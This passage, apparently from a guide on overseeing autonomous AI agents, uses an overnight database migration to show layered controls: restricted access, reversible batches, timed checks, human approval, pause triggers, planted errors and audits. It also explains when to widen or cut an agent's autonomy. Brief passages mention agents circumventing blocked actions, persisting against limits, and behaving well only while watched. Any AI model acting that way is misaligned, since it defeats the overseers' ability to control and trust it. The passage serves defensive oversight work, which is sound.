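A company can reduce this problem by choosing layers that rely on different information. A network block works even if the agent hides its intentions, and a test of the finished product works even if the agent's log is false. The company can then plant errors to find out which layers fail together. If a monitor and an audit both miss the same eight of ten planted errors, using both adds little protection over using one.

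### An overnight database migration

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to move 12 million orders from an old database to a new one. The job takes about eight hours, and nobody wants to stay up for it. The numbers are illustrative.

The shop first sets the agent's scope by limiting its account to reading the old database and writing to the new one. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes this kind of arrangement, in which a specification states the permitted behaviour and software outside the agent enforces it. If the agent forgets an instruction after six hours, it still can't delete an order from the old database, because its account lacks permission.

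Next, the shop makes the steps reversible. Customers keep using the old database all night, while the agent copies one month of orders at a time. The harness saves the new database after each batch, so a mistake means repeating some work instead of losing orders. A separate program records new orders and adds them to the new database in the morning.

During the run, software checks the work by comparing the number and value of orders in both databases. Each check takes three minutes, and trial runs suggest one error every four hours. The formula for check intervals gives about 38 minutes, so after every 38 minutes of work, the shop runs a check as soon as the current batch ends.

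Under Singapore's guidance, which Bengio and colleagues cite, a person should approve high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has specified. Here a person must approve the switch to the new database, any deletion of old data and any decision to discard orders. If at 2 am the agent finds 300 orders with no customer attached, it puts them in a separate table and continues, so a person can decide in the morning what to do with them.

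The run pauses automatically in these cases:

- The same batch fails its check twice.
- Automated approval refuses three actions in a row.
- The agent tries another route to something the harness has blocked.
- The log stops recording.

If the agent only slows the shop's website, the harness limits the agent's speed instead of stopping it. The on-call engineer gets a message at night only if customers are affected or the agent seems to be evading a limit. Every other pause can wait until morning because the old database is still working.

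In the morning, the shop runs acceptance tests that the agent hasn't seen. Software compares all 12 million orders, because even if 1,000 randomly chosen orders all matched, the 3/n bound would allow a 0.3% error rate, or 36,000 wrong orders. The shop also runs the previous day's customer searches and reports against both databases. This could expose a mistake in the plan itself, such as leaving out the refunds table, which the order comparison wouldn't catch. Engineers practise switching back before a person approves the change, and they keep the old database for a month.

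Finally, an engineer who didn't plan the migration audits part of the trajectory, reading every refused action, every command that did something other than copy data, and 50 random actions from the rest. The shop also plants a few wrong orders in a test copy to see whether its checks find them. Preparing all of this might take two people one day, which would be excessive for a small internal list but reasonable for records the shop depends on.

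### When to give an agent more freedom, and when to take it back

The shop shouldn't keep these settings forever. In Principle 10 of the companion report, Bengio and colleagues say people should make decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If an agent proves reliable, people can relax the approval requirements, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Bengio and colleagues don't specify how good the agent's record has to be, but four measures can help a company decide.

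| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | Share of stops after which a person let the agent continue unchanged | A tired reviewer can make a justified stop look needless |
| Misses | Share of planted errors that got past the checks | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Time to detection | Time from a harmful action to the alert | It leaves out harm that nobody detected |
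| Reverted work | Share of finished work that people undo within a month | It stays low if nobody looks for faults |

The measures are most useful together. If needless stops fall while the miss rate stays the same, the checks have improved, but if misses rise, somebody may just have made the checks more lenient.

Thirty clean migrations would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in ten fails. That could justify checking the agent less often, because a failed copy sets the shop back only a night, but it wouldn't justify letting the agent switch the live database alone. Even 300 clean migrations would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and at one a night they would take most of a year, by which time the shop would probably have changed models. Making such a switch reversible is usually quicker than waiting for a long enough record. The shop could send 1% of customers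 to the new database first and switch them back if anything goes wrong.

A good record also applies only to the model, harness and kind of work that produced it. When the model changes, the shop can turn past failures into tests and run a few migrations under the old settings before relaxing them. A better model may make fewer copying errors but be more persistent when something blocks it, as OpenAI's long-running model was. That would justify checking for errors less often, but not giving the model wider access. Changing one setting at a time also makes it easier to tell what caused a new problem.

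A deeper weakness of earned autonomy is that an agent that behaves well only while people watch it closely would build up the same record as a reliable one. Bengio and colleagues say their report doesn't address agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. A company can guard against such agents by keeping firm limits on access and making some checks unannounced, however good the record is.

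A company should be quicker to reduce an agent's freedom than to extend it. If an agent's failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of any failure in its first 100 runs would be only about 10%, so one serious failure in those runs is strong reason to doubt the estimate. A deliberate attempt to get around a limit should end the run and bring back human approval for that kind of action. An accidental copying error might only require more frequent checks. The company should also tighten its controls if it can no longer see what the agent is doing, for instance because logs are missing or the monitor starts to miss planted errors.

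Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Amazon Web Services for a system that detects security events and automatically reduces an agent's autonomy in response. An automatic rule suits overnight work because the person who would otherwise decide is asleep. It also avoids the mistake OpenAI's responders made in June, when they let a suspicious run continue.
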